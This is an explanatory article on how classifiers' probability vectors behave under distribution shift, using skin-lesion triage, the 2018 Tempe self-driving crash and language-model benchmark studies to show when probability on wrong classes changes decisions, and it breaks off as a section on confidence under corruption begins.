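# Evaluating classifiers under distribution shift when the true class receives low probability

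## What does a classifier report, and what is distribution shift?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Spam filters classify e-mail, and medical programs classify X-rays, eye scans or photographs of skin. To build a classifier, developers collect examples whose class is already known, and a machine-learning algorithm adjusts the program until its outputs fit them. Most classifiers output a probability for every class. These probabilities can be very good on data that resemble the training examples. On unfamiliar data, the true class (the one the case really belongs to) may get almost no probability, and the resulting harm depends greatly on which classes get the probability instead. For example, a classifier may give a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, a probability near zero. If nearly all the rest falls on another cancer, the doctor will take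 a tissue sample (a biopsy), and the laboratory will probably still find the melanoma. If it falls on a harmless mole, the patient will go home without a biopsy. Both errors lower accuracy, the share of cases labelled correctly, by the same amount.

### From probabilities to a label and to an action

For each case, a classifier with K classes outputs K numbers, none of them negative, that sum to 1. This is the probability vector. The entry for the true class is p_y, and the remaining 1 − p_y lies on the wrong classes, a term that covers every class other than the true one, whatever the classifier predicted. Neural networks usually reach the vector in two steps. The network computes a raw score z_k for each class k, which can be any number, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

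p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

*Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* (Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula in a classifier for four skin conditions. The division makes the probabilities of the four diagnoses sum to 1 for any input, even a photograph of a shoe.

Users often want a single label. The usual rule, which *Robustness quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) also follows, picks the class with the highest probability and breaks the rare tie arbitrarily. This discards most of the probability vector, so with three classes, (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) and (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) give the same label.

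Choosing an action takes more information, because some mistakes are worse than others. A cost matrix lists how bad each action is for each true class. Suppose a mail program sorts messages into spam, newsletters and personal letters, and can either delete a message or keep it. The costs below and the probabilities for one message are invented.

| True class | Probability | Cost of deleting | Cost of keeping |
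|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| Newsletter | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| Personal letter | 0.10 | 20 | 0 |

The expected cost of an action is the sum, over the classes, of the probability times the cost. Deleting comes to 0.80 × 0 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.10 × 20 = 2.1, and keeping comes to 0.80 × 1 = 0.8. The least-cost action is therefore to keep the message, even though its label is "spam". In general, if C(k, a) is the cost of action a when the true class is k, the least-cost action is the one that makes

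p_1 C(1, a) + … + p_K C(K, a)

as small as possible. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, call it the Bayes decision and point out that the actions need not correspond to the classes. One of them can be to abstain. Taking the largest entry as the label turns out to be a special case: it is the least-cost action when there is one action per class and every mistake costs the same. In medicine that is seldom a fair description of the stakes.

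The chosen action is least-cost only according to the vector. The user bears the realised cost, which is the matrix entry for the action taken and the true class. Suppose the program had given the same message the vector (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). Deleting would then have an expected cost of 0.21 and keeping one of 0.98, so the program would delete. If the message was in fact a personal letter, the realised cost is 20, far above the expected 0.21, because the vector was wrong even though the arithmetic was correct.

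A proper score is a number, computed from the forecast probabilities and the true class, whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. A forecaster scored this way has no reason to report anything but what she believes. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) name the Brier score and the logarithmic score (log loss) as the most popular examples. A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, when a calibrated filter gives messages a 70 percent probability of being spam, about 70 percent of them are spam. Ferrer and Ramos observe that a calibrated classifier can still be useless, since one that returns the overall class shares for every case is perfectly calibrated but carries no information about any of them.

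### The kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers trained a classifier and the data on which people use it. *Shift Happens* (2021) puts the definition formally, as any change in the joint distribution P(X, Y) of the input X and the class Y, that is, in how often each combination of input and class occurs. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting this distribution into factors:

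P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

P(X) is the distribution of inputs, and P(Y | X) gives the probability of each class for a given input. P(Y) gives the proportion of each class, and P(X | Y) is the distribution of inputs within each class. Most standard names for shifts refer to which of these distributions changes and which stays the same.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the probability of each class given an input does not ("covariate" is the statistical term for an input variable). *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a classifier that learned to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs and is then given cartoons. A drawn cat is still a cat, so the relation between picture and class is unchanged. The shift would not harm a classifier that had learned this relation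 exactly for all inputs. Real classifiers learn it only approximately, and mostly in the region where they had examples, so covariate shift can still hurt them, as *Shift Happens* notes.

Under label shift, the proportions of the classes change, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. A clinic sees more influenza in January than in July, though the disease causes much the same fever and cough in both months. This changes the correct probabilities. A patient with the same symptoms is more likely to have influenza in January, so a classifier trained on July's patients will give influenza too low a probability in January.

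The relation between input and class can also change, which the literature calls concept shift. For example, *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that the same soft drink has different names in different parts of the United States. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) cites sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, whose official definition moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ failure, so an unchanged patient record could then belong to a different class. According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), this kind of shift is the hardest to deal with because the learning procedure has no access to what changed, and any remedy needs new information, possibly newly labelled examples. If people swapped the words "cat" and "dog" overnight, pictures of the animals would stay the same, so inspecting them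 could not reveal the swap.

A class may also be absent from training altogether. Suppose someone points a bird-identification app trained only on garden birds at an escaped parrot. The vector has no entry for parrots, so p_y is zero by construction and all the probability goes to wrong classes. Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, measured the effect in dermatology using entries to a public 2019 challenge. The 64 teams received 25,331 training images of eight skin diseases from Vienna and Barcelona. The test images also included other diseases, which the algorithms were supposed to put in a ninth category for anything unfamiliar. On such images, the algorithms were right 6 percent of the time and dermatologists 26 percent. The 25 best algorithms put 47.1 percent of the images from untrained diseases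 into a cancer class, which in a clinic would have led to many needless biopsies. The exact rates may not apply to current systems, but any classifier whose vector lacks an entry for the true class has the same problem.

The literature uses these terms less consistently than this list suggests. For example, new imaging equipment may change how a disease looks in images without changing how common each disease is. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) classifies such a change as concept shift, whereas Butler and colleagues give it a separate name. They also stress that several shifts usually occur together, at least in healthcare, and that misidentifying the shift leads to the wrong fix. In their hypothetical case, a sepsis classifier fails at a second hospital, where the inputs are visibly different. The investigators treat this as covariate shift and reweight the training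 data to give more weight to cases resembling the new hospital's patients. This hardly helps, because the second hospital uses different monitors, so the same patient yields different readings there and a given reading no longer means the same thing. Calibrating the measurements would have solved the problem.

### Why a random test set misses all of this

Developers normally check a classifier by shuffling their data, training on one part and measuring performance on the rest. This exposes a classifier that has merely memorised its training examples. But because the split is random, both parts have the same kinds of input and the same class shares, apart from chance variation, and their labels follow the same definitions. If the source never recorded a disease, for example, neither part contains it. A larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of how well the classifier performs on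 data from that source.

*Dive into Deep Learning* describes a roadside detector for self-driving cars whose developers added synthetic images from a game engine to their training data. It worked very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture, and the detector had learned to recognise that texture. A random split of the engine's images could not have exposed the fault, because the texture would have appeared in both the training and test parts. Random splits can overstate a classifier's performance even without distribution shift. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues, 2026) explains how observations close in space or time leak information from the training part into the test part. Two photographs of the same patient's mole would also leak information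 if one were in each part.

Skin-lesion classifiers can perform much worse on images from a new location. *NeuroPlast*, a 2026 paper on a component for neural networks, reports on a model trained on images from Vienna. Its accuracy was 81.7 percent in cross-validation, a repeated form of the random split, but 65.2 percent on images from Barcelona without retraining. The share of melanomas it recognised fell from 45.2 to 18.6 percent. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have overlooked both this drop and the fact that the model was already missing more than half of the melanomas in Vienna.

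Shakir and colleagues found a drop of similar size. They trained classifiers on dermoscopy images, which doctors take through a magnifying skin microscope, and tested them on 1,376 smartphone photographs from Brazil. Averaged over five training runs, accuracy fell from 82 to 66 percent, and the classifiers labeled about 43 percent of the melanomas in the Brazilian photographs as moles, a rough figure because there were only 52 melanomas. The class shares had also changed. Moles made up about 70 percent of the training collection but 18 percent of the Brazilian one, while basal-cell carcinoma, a common and usually slow-growing skin cancer, rose from 5 to 61 percent. To separate the effect of class shares from other influences, the researchers repeatedly drew samples with equal numbers from each class in both collections. The gap in macro-F1, a measure that combines missed cases with false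 alarms and weighs every class equally, shrank from 19.4 to 14.8 percentage points. The difference in class shares therefore explains part of the loss, probably the smaller part. Because the collections also differ in other ways, the researchers decline to attribute the rest to the smartphones alone, which seems right.

### A classifier that moves to another hospital

A simpler, invented example lets us follow individual probabilities. A hospital trains a classifier on its own images of skin lesions, and a second hospital then uses it. Two of the four classes are cancers (melanoma and squamous-cell carcinoma), and two are harmless (benign mole and benign keratosis, a rough, wart-like growth). For each lesion, the doctor at the second hospital receives a vector of four probabilities, one for each class, and has to decide whether to take a biopsy.

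Moving the classifier to the second hospital can involve every kind of shift. The patients there may be older, with skin that looks different around the lesion. The hospital may be a referral centre that receives suspicious cases from general practitioners, so melanomas are more frequent. Its pathologists may draw the line between an unusual mole and an early melanoma slightly differently. Some of its patients will have basal-cell carcinoma, which has no entry in the vector. For these patients, the classifier assigns all the probability to wrong classes, and whether the doctor takes a biopsy depends on how much it assigns to the two cancers in the vector.

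## When do the probabilities of wrong classes change a decision?

Suppose a patient at the second hospital has a melanoma, and the classifier gives melanoma a probability of only 0.01. The doctor can take a biopsy or send the patient home. Sending home a patient with cancer has a loss of 20, a needless biopsy has a loss of 1, and the right action has a loss of 0. These losses are invented, and only their ratio affects the decision. Forecasts P, Q and R are three probability vectors the classifier might produce for this lesion, and they differ only in how they divide the remaining 0.99 among the other classes.

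| Forecast | Melanoma (true class) | Carcinoma | Mole | Keratosis | Both cancers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Q | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| R | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Let c be the combined probability of the two cancers. A biopsy is needless only if the lesion is harmless, so its expected loss is 1 − c. The expected loss of a discharge is 20c. The biopsy has the lower expected loss when 1 − c is less than 20c, which happens when c exceeds 1/21, or about 0.048.

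| Forecast | Expected cost of biopsy | Expected cost of discharge | Least-cost action | Realised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.02 | 19.60 | Biopsy | 0 |
| Q | 0.98 | 0.40 | Discharge | 20 |
| R | 0.66 | 6.80 | Biopsy | 0 |

Under P, the patient gets the right care, but for the wrong reason. R assigns carcinoma a probability of one in three, which is easily high enough to justify a biopsy given these losses. Under Q, the doctor accepts an expected loss of 0.40, and the actual loss is 20.

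These decisions would stay the same even if a missed cancer were weighted quite differently against a needless biopsy. If a missed cancer is r times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + r). R leads to a biopsy whenever r is above about 1.9, and Q leads to a discharge whenever r is below 49. At r = 100 the threshold is 1/101, slightly less than 0.01, so the probability of melanoma alone justifies a biopsy, however the classifier divides the rest.

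### Splitting the expected cost

The same calculation works for any classifier and any cost matrix. As before, C(k, a) is the cost of action a when the true class is k, and y stands for the true class. The expected cost of a is

p_y C(y, a) + (1 − p_y) A(a)

where A(a) is the average cost of a over the wrong classes. This average weights each wrong class k by its share of the remaining probability, p_k / (1 − p_y). The division among the wrong classes affects the expected cost only through A(a). The doctor cannot split the cost this way, because she does not know the true class, but someone who evaluates the classifier afterwards can.

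For a discharge, the true class contributes 0.01 × 20 = 0.20 to the expected cost under all three forecasts. The wrong classes contribute 19.40 under P, 0.20 under Q and 6.60 under R. The expected costs differ only because the forecasts assign different probabilities to carcinoma, the only wrong class for which a discharge is costly.

If p_y is above 1/21, the doctor takes a biopsy regardless of the other probabilities, because melanoma alone puts the combined probability of the two cancers over the threshold. Below 1/21, the decision depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes. At p_y = 0.01, carcinoma needs a probability above 0.038 for the doctor to take a biopsy. That is a small part of the remaining 0.99, so most ways of dividing it would lead to a biopsy. Q is dangerous because it puts nearly all the probability on harmless classes.

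For two actions, a general formula gives the value of p_y above which the division stops mattering. Let g be the saving from the right action when the true class is y. Let h be the most that this action can cost in excess of the alternative if one of the wrong classes were true. Provided h is positive, the right action is certain to be the least-cost action when p_y g exceeds (1 − p_y) h, or

p_y > h / (g + h)

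For a melanoma, g is 20 and h is 1, so the threshold is again 1/21. For a harmless mole, the right action is to discharge the patient, so g is 1 and h is 20. This raises the threshold to 20/21, or about 0.952. Suppose the classifier gives the true class, mole, a probability of 0.90. If the other 0.10 is on keratosis, the doctor discharges the patient. If it is on melanoma, she takes a needless biopsy. So the way the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes can change a decision even when the true class has most of the probability, although the damage here is only 1.

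### When the division makes no difference

With two classes, the single wrong class receives all of 1 − p_y, as in a spam filter that distinguishes only spam from other mail. With more classes, the way 1 − p_y is divided among the wrong ones does not affect the decision if each action has the same consequences for all of them. Suppose a clinic must decide whether to book an operating theatre that it uses only for melanomas, and an unused booking costs the same whatever the lesion turns out to be. If the lesion is a melanoma, the decision depends only on p_y.

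Some wrong classes can also be interchangeable. In the biopsy example, each action has the same loss for a mole as for a keratosis, so moving probability from one to the other doesn't change the decision. The decision depends only on the total probability of each group of classes with equal losses.

Suppose a program must output only the most probable label, and all errors are equally bad. If the true class is not the most probable, it makes no difference which wrong class is. With K classes, this is certain to happen when the true class's probability, p_y, is below 1/K, because some other class must then have more than 1/K. If p_y is above one half, the label is always right. Between 1/K and one half, whether the label is right depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes. All three forecasts for the melanoma give the true class a probability well below 1/4,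 so each receives a loss of 1 under a rule that assigns that loss to any wrong label.

### Shortlists, broader categories and later evidence

People also use probability vectors without an explicit cost matrix. For example, a program may show the doctor the two most likely diagnoses. The true class makes the list if at most one wrong class has a higher probability, so it helps if most of the wrong probability is on a single class. Suppose the true class is melanoma and its probability is 0.03. With the vector (0.03, 0.01, 0.95, 0.01), in the usual order, melanoma comes second and the doctor sees it, but with (0.03, 0.33, 0.32, 0.32) it comes last. The second vector is better for the biopsy decision, because its cancers total 0.36, which leads to a biopsy, while those in the first total 0.04, which leads to a discharge. No way of dividing the wrong probability is best for every use, and this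 is also true for programs that abstain or vary the length of the list.

A user may also need only a broader category, such as whether a lesion is cancer. That probability is p_y plus the probability the classifier gives to the other cancer. P gives cancer 0.98, so it gets the category right even though its diagnosis is wrong. R gives cancer 0.34, so a program that reported the more likely category would call the lesion harmless. The doctor should still take the biopsy, because missing a cancer is much worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy, which puts the threshold far below one half.

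Later evidence brings in the wrong classes through Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. If L_k is the probability of seeing the new evidence when the true class is k, the updated probability of class k is

p_k L_k / (p_1 L_1 + … + p_K L_K)

This form assumes that, within each class, the new evidence is independent of what the classifier saw in the photograph. Suppose the lesion doubles in size within three months, as 80 percent of the cancers and 2 percent of the harmless growths do (these figures are also invented). Under Q, the probability of melanoma rises from 0.01 to 0.22, and that of the two cancers together rises to 0.45. The doctor would now take a biopsy, three months late. New evidence can raise the probability of the true class much only if that evidence is less likely under the classes that have most of the probability. Under P, melanoma stays at about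 0.01, because carcinoma already has nearly all the probability and is just as likely to double in size.

P and R both lead to an immediate biopsy, but they can lead to different diagnoses afterwards. Suppose the laboratory finds a feature that is 50 times as common in melanoma as in carcinoma and absent from harmless lesions, and a program mechanically combines this finding with the classifier's vector. Under P, the odds of melanoma against carcinoma rise from 1:97 to 50:97, so carcinoma remains more likely. Under R, they rise from 1:33 to 50:33, so melanoma becomes more likely. If the true class has a probability of exactly zero, no evidence can raise it, so such a program could never arrive at basal-cell carcinoma, which has no entry in the vector.

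The probabilities of wrong classes also matter when a language model answers the same question many times and the user takes the most frequent answer. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), the accuracy of this method after many repetitions depends on the most frequent wrong answer. Suppose the model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time. More repetitions make the user less likely to end up with the right answer if one wrong answer appears 40 percent of the time, but more likely if there are seven wrong answers that each appear 10 percent of the time.

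### The collision in Tempe

The choice among wrong classes can affect a machine's actions, as one fatal crash shows. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the automated driving system had computed in the seconds before the impact.

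The system classified detected objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other", for unknown objects. It predicted an object's path from the typical goal of its class and the object's earlier positions. For example, it generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along it. It assigned no goal to objects classified as "other" and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the system predicted a new path without using the object's earlier positions.

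| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
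| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, none of these predictions put her in the path of the car, which was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. The system never classified her as a pedestrian. It had no predefined goal for pedestrians outside a crosswalk, but it could use their measured speed to predict that they would cross, as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It is uncertain how well this would have worked, since the NTSB also found that the design did not account for jaywalkers.

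If the system had kept one class for her, even a wrong one, it would also have kept the record of her earlier positions, which would have shown her moving across the road. That might still not have been enough, because the system predicted travel along the left lane whenever it held the class "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a moment. Uber's engineers later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes.

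Classification was only one of the causes. When the system detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it suppressed braking for one second to guard against false alarms. By then, the braking it was permitted to use could not prevent the collision, and it was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB also criticised the company's inadequate oversight of its operators.

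The NTSB case is good evidence that two wrong classes can lead to different actions, and that switching between them can itself cause harm if later stages of the system rely on a stable class. The agency's timeline gives one class at a time and no probabilities, so we can't tell how much probability "pedestrian" received. It also doesn't establish that the scene differed from the training data.

### Wrong answers in multiple-choice tests

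Language models provide more systematic evidence. Researchers often test them with multiple-choice questions, treating the offered answers as classes and counting the one to which the model gives the highest probability as its choice. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, investigated why results on such tests are hard to predict from the amount of computation used in training, although a model's average success at predicting ordinary text improves quite regularly with more computation.

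The researchers tested five families of models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the score correlated with training computation across the versions of a family. They first scored each model by the probability it assigned to the right answer among all the texts it could have produced. On ARC Challenge, a collection of school science questions, this score had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90 percent of the questions. When they rescaled the probabilities so that those of the offered answers summed to 1, the share fell to about 40 percent. Converting the rescaled probabilities into right or wrong answers weakened the correlation further.

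Rescaling divides the probability of the right answer by a total that includes the wrong ones, so the rescaled probability can fall even when the original probability rises. Suppose that more training raises the right answer from 0.001 to 0.010 and one wrong answer from 0.001 to 0.030, with the other options negligible. The right answer is now ten times as probable, but its rescaled probability has fallen from 0.50 to 0.25, and the model chooses the wrong answer. Schaeffer and colleagues give a similar example for accuracy. If the right one of four answers has a probability of 0.4, the model is right when the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly and wrong when it all falls on one alternative. In their data, the probability of the wrong answers could vary by several orders of magnitude for the same probability of the right one.

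The pattern also appeared beyond ARC Challenge. The researchers ranked the scores by how closely they correlated with computation, from the raw probability of the right answer down to accuracy, and compared the rankings across benchmarks, model families and summary statistics. The same order appeared in at least 82 percent of the combinations under each of three measures of correlation. However, the models were small even for 2024, with at most 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and the study varied the amount of training but did not test distribution shift. It therefore supports the claim that p_y alone does not determine whether an answer is right, but it does not show how shift changes the probabilities of the wrong classes.

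It is less clear whether these fluctuations also make a benchmark's total score unpredictable. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that they need not cancel out over many questions, because moving probability between two wrong answers matters only when one of them competes with the right answer. Lourie, Hu and Cho also found irregular behaviour in whole tasks in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). Only 18 of the 46 tasks they re-examined improved smoothly and predictably as the models became better at predicting text. On one test of common-sense questions, results rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a clean trend in another that offered more answer choices. The two studies also differed in other ways, so the number of wrong answers may not explain the difference in results.

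Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a more favourable result with 130 training experiments and models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted a simple curve to the accuracy on each of twelve benchmarks,

−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, C is training computation, and A and α are constants for the benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first adjusted Q so that random guessing counts as zero. The curves predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation, with an average error of about 2 percentage points. They left results close to random guessing out of the fit, and they kept the ratio of training text to model size fixed. Within those limits, much of the irregularity in single questions seems to average out after all.

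*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan et al., 2026) trains a neural network to forecast a model's accuracy on 66 tasks from its earlier accuracies and its probabilities for individual pieces of text. The average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for the usual method, which fits a curve to the model's average performance on text. The network did not receive the probabilities of the wrong answers, so a total score can be forecast fairly well without modelling them separately, even though they decide whether the model gets individual questions right. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho et al., 2026) nevertheless concludes from the literature that carefully chosen metrics reduce the irregularities without eliminating them.

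How useful the probabilities of wrong answers are may also depend on how good the model already is. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 collections of text and used small models to predict which collection would produce the more accurate model at one billion parameters. For most small models, the probability of the right answer predicted this at least as well as any other score. When the compute used for prediction was close to that of the full-size models, accuracy and scores that penalise probability on wrong answers tended to predict better. A plausible explanation is that the way a weak model distributes probability among wrong answers is mostly noise, while a stronger model's distribution resembles the one that will determine its final accuracy.

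Experiments that change the wrong answers are closer to the situation of P, Q and R. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes pooling the options of several questions, so that five questions with four options each become five questions with the same twenty options. A model that recognises the right answer still chooses it, but one that chose it only as the least implausible of four may now prefer an option written for another question. The paper calls the resulting loss of accuracy the "elimination credit", the part of the original score that was due to weak alternatives.

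*Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) reports how newer models' accuracy changed when the number of options for the same 30 target items increased from 4 to 100. With wrong options from the easier levels, a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell only from 99.98 to 98.98 percent accuracy, while EXAONE-4.0-32B, a model from the South Korean company LG, fell from 99.8 to 71.4 percent. EXAONE's accuracy also depended more on the right answer's position in the list than the other models' accuracy did, so difficulty with long lists probably explains part of its drop.

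## What does distribution shift do to the predicted probabilities?

Forecasts P, Q and R all give the melanoma a probability of 0.01. A classifier can produce such a low probability for several reasons. Its probabilities may still reflect how common each disease was in the training data, which simple arithmetic can correct. It may rely on features that mean something different at the new hospital, which is much harder to fix. Or a different patient may have a disease that has no entry in the probability vector.

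### When only the class shares have changed

Under label shift, melanomas look the same as before but are more or less common. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class k for an image x at the old hospital is

P_old(k | x) = P(x | k) · P_old(k) / P_old(x)

The term P(x | k) describes how often images like x occur among cases of class k, and it is the same at both hospitals. Writing the same equation for the new hospital and dividing one by the other gives

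P_new(k | x) = P_old(k | x) · [P_new(k) / P_old(k)] · [P_old(x) / P_new(x)]

The last factor is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The correction therefore multiplies each probability by the ratio of the class's new share to its old share, then divides all the results by their sum.

Suppose there are only two classes, melanoma and everything else. Melanomas make up 5 percent of the training data but 50 percent of the cases at a new clinic, and the classifier gives a lesion a 0.30 probability of being melanoma.

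| Class | Reported probability | New share / old share | Product | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.30 | 0.50 / 0.05 = 10 | 3.00 | 0.89 |
| Everything else | 0.70 | 0.50 / 0.95 = 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.11 |

Updating only the starting odds corrects the classifier's prediction for the new clinic. In the training data, the odds of melanoma were 1:19 before anyone looked at the image and 3:7 afterwards, so the image raised them by a factor of about 8. At the new clinic the odds start at 1:1, and the same factor raises them to about 8:1, a probability of 0.89.

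The correction can also fix forecast Q. Suppose that melanoma's share again rises from 5 to 50 percent and the other three classes keep their proportions to one another. The probability of melanoma then rises from 0.01 to 0.16, and the combined probability of the two cancers rises from 0.02 to 0.17. The combined probability is well above the threshold of 0.048, so the doctor takes a biopsy.

However, this depends on the classifier estimating a very small probability accurately. If it had given melanoma 0.001 instead of 0.01 and added the difference to mole, the corrected probability of the two cancers would be only about 0.03, and the doctor would send the patient home. At the old hospital, this difference hardly mattered, and checking it would have taken thousands of cases.

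The problem can arise even if the classifier is never moved to a new setting. *Shift Happens* notes that developers of medical classifiers often deliberately include a large share of patients with the disease in the training data. If half the training cases are melanomas but only 5 percent of the patients have one, the correction instead lowers a reported melanoma probability of 0.89 to 0.30.

### Adjusting to known class shares

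This correction assumes that nothing but the class shares has changed and that the old probabilities were accurate. In *Shift Happens*, Heiser, Allikivi and Kull propose methods that need neither assumption. The user only has to know the class shares in the new data. For example, a country may have records of how common each subtype of a disease is, but no measurements with which to train a new classifier. (Estimating unknown shares is a separate problem.)

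Suppose half the lesions at a clinic are melanomas, but the classifier gives melanoma an average probability of 0.20. Its melanoma probabilities are then too low on average, even if nobody knows which ones are too low. Heiser and his co-authors call a set of predictions "adjusted" if the average probability of every class equals that class's actual share of the cases.

Two simple adjustments can make the average predictions match the new class shares. Additive adjustment adds the same amount to every prediction for a class, here 0.30 for melanoma, and subtracts the same total from the other classes. Multiplicative adjustment multiplies each class's probability by a weight and rescales, with the weights chosen so that the averages match. The label-shift correction also multiplies and rescales, but it calculates its weights directly from the old and new class shares. If only the class shares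 have changed and the old probabilities were accurate, it gives essentially the same result as multiplicative adjustment in a large sample.

If the shares are exactly right, additive adjustment always improves the average Brier score and multiplicative adjustment always improves the average log loss, unless the predictions were already adjusted. But each adjustment can make the other score worse. Additive adjustment can also produce probabilities outside the range 0 to 1. In the example, it would raise a lesion's melanoma probability from 0.90 to 1.20.

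The researchers' own method, bounded general adjustment, always produces valid probabilities and works for any proper score. It picks the set of predictions closest to the original ones, among all sets of valid probability vectors for the new cases whose averages match the known class shares. The distance measure comes from the chosen score; for the Brier score, it is the sum of squared differences.

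This always helps because the sets of predictions with the right averages form a convex region, which means that any mixture of two of them also belongs to it. The true labels, written as vectors of zeros and ones, also have the right averages, so they lie in this region. Moving from a point outside a convex region to the nearest point inside brings you closer to every point in the region, including the true labels. The average loss falls by at least the distance between the old and the adjusted predictions.

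The guarantee covers only the average over all cases. Individual predictions can get worse, and a better average score need not lead to better decisions about biopsies. The guarantee also requires the exact class shares among the cases in question, and people rarely know them.

To test the effect of approximate class shares, Heiser and his co-authors took 590 sets of predictions from a public repository and created four kinds of shift by changing the class shares, relabelling some cases, removing cases with certain feature values, or doing all three. They then gave the methods class shares that were either exact or off by up to 8 percentage points, making 17,527 adjustments in total. With inexact shares, their method sometimes made the predictions worse, but its average improvement was still larger than that of the label-shift correction in all 15 comparisons on the Brier score and in 13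 of 15 on log loss. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the label-shift correction, since three of the four shifts violate its assumptions. The researchers also excluded any set of predictions containing a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so the experiment provides little evidence about the most extreme forecasts.

### Misleading features and missing classes

A classifier can also fail because it relies on the wrong features, as the roadside detector did with the game engine's texture. *LCA-on-the-Line* (Shi, Gare and colleagues, 2024) simulates this problem with four classes. One feature separated the classes very well but was missing from the new data, while another separated them less well but remained available. A model that used the first feature was wrong 14 percent of the time on familiar data and 75 percent of the time on the new data, which is no better than guessing. A model that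 used the second was wrong 33 percent of the time on familiar data and 32 percent on the new data. Anyone who chose the model with the lower error on familiar data would have picked the one that did worse on the new data. The researchers designed the simulation to produce this result, so it illustrates the mechanism but isn't evidence of how common it is.

A single misleading feature can make a classifier so confident because the formula that turns raw scores into probabilities uses exponentials. Adding 4.6 to one class's score multiplies its odds against every other class by about 100. Suppose the melanoma itself would give all four classes the same score, and so a probability of 0.25 each. At the old hospital, doctors usually photographed moles in bright light, so the network learned to add 4.6 to the mole score whenever the light is bright. The new hospital takes this photograph in bright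 light too, so the probabilities become 0.97 for mole and 0.01 for each of the other classes, which is forecast Q.

If bright light had accompanied carcinoma in the training data, the classifier would have produced forecast P. If bright light had instead lowered the melanoma score by 3.5, the classifier would have produced forecast R. So the same kind of fault can produce all three forecasts, and which wrong class gets the probability depends on what the misleading feature accompanied in training.

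Adjustment to known class shares can repair this if the feature shifts every photograph's scores equally. For example, if the new hospital takes all its photographs in bright light, every mole score is 4.6 too high. Multiplying every mole probability by the same small weight and rescaling then corrects the error, and multiplicative adjustment will give roughly the right weight if the classifier was otherwise accurate. If only some of the photographs are bright, no single weight corrects them all.

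If the new hospital's pathologists use different criteria to distinguish moles from melanomas, the classifier can be confidently wrong even when it identifies the image's features correctly. A probability of 0.97 for mole may have been accurate under the old criteria.

With a new disease, such as basal-cell carcinoma in our example, the four probabilities still sum to 1. The formula depends only on the differences between the scores, so the scores (5, 1, 1, 1) and (−5, −9, −9, −9) both give the first class a probability of 0.95. Even if four low scores indicated that the lesion resembles none of the four classes, the probabilities would not show it.

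### How confidence changes under shift

The classic measurements come from Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained networks on the image collections CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes), then tested them on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, each at five levels of intensity. The true class was always one of the training classes.

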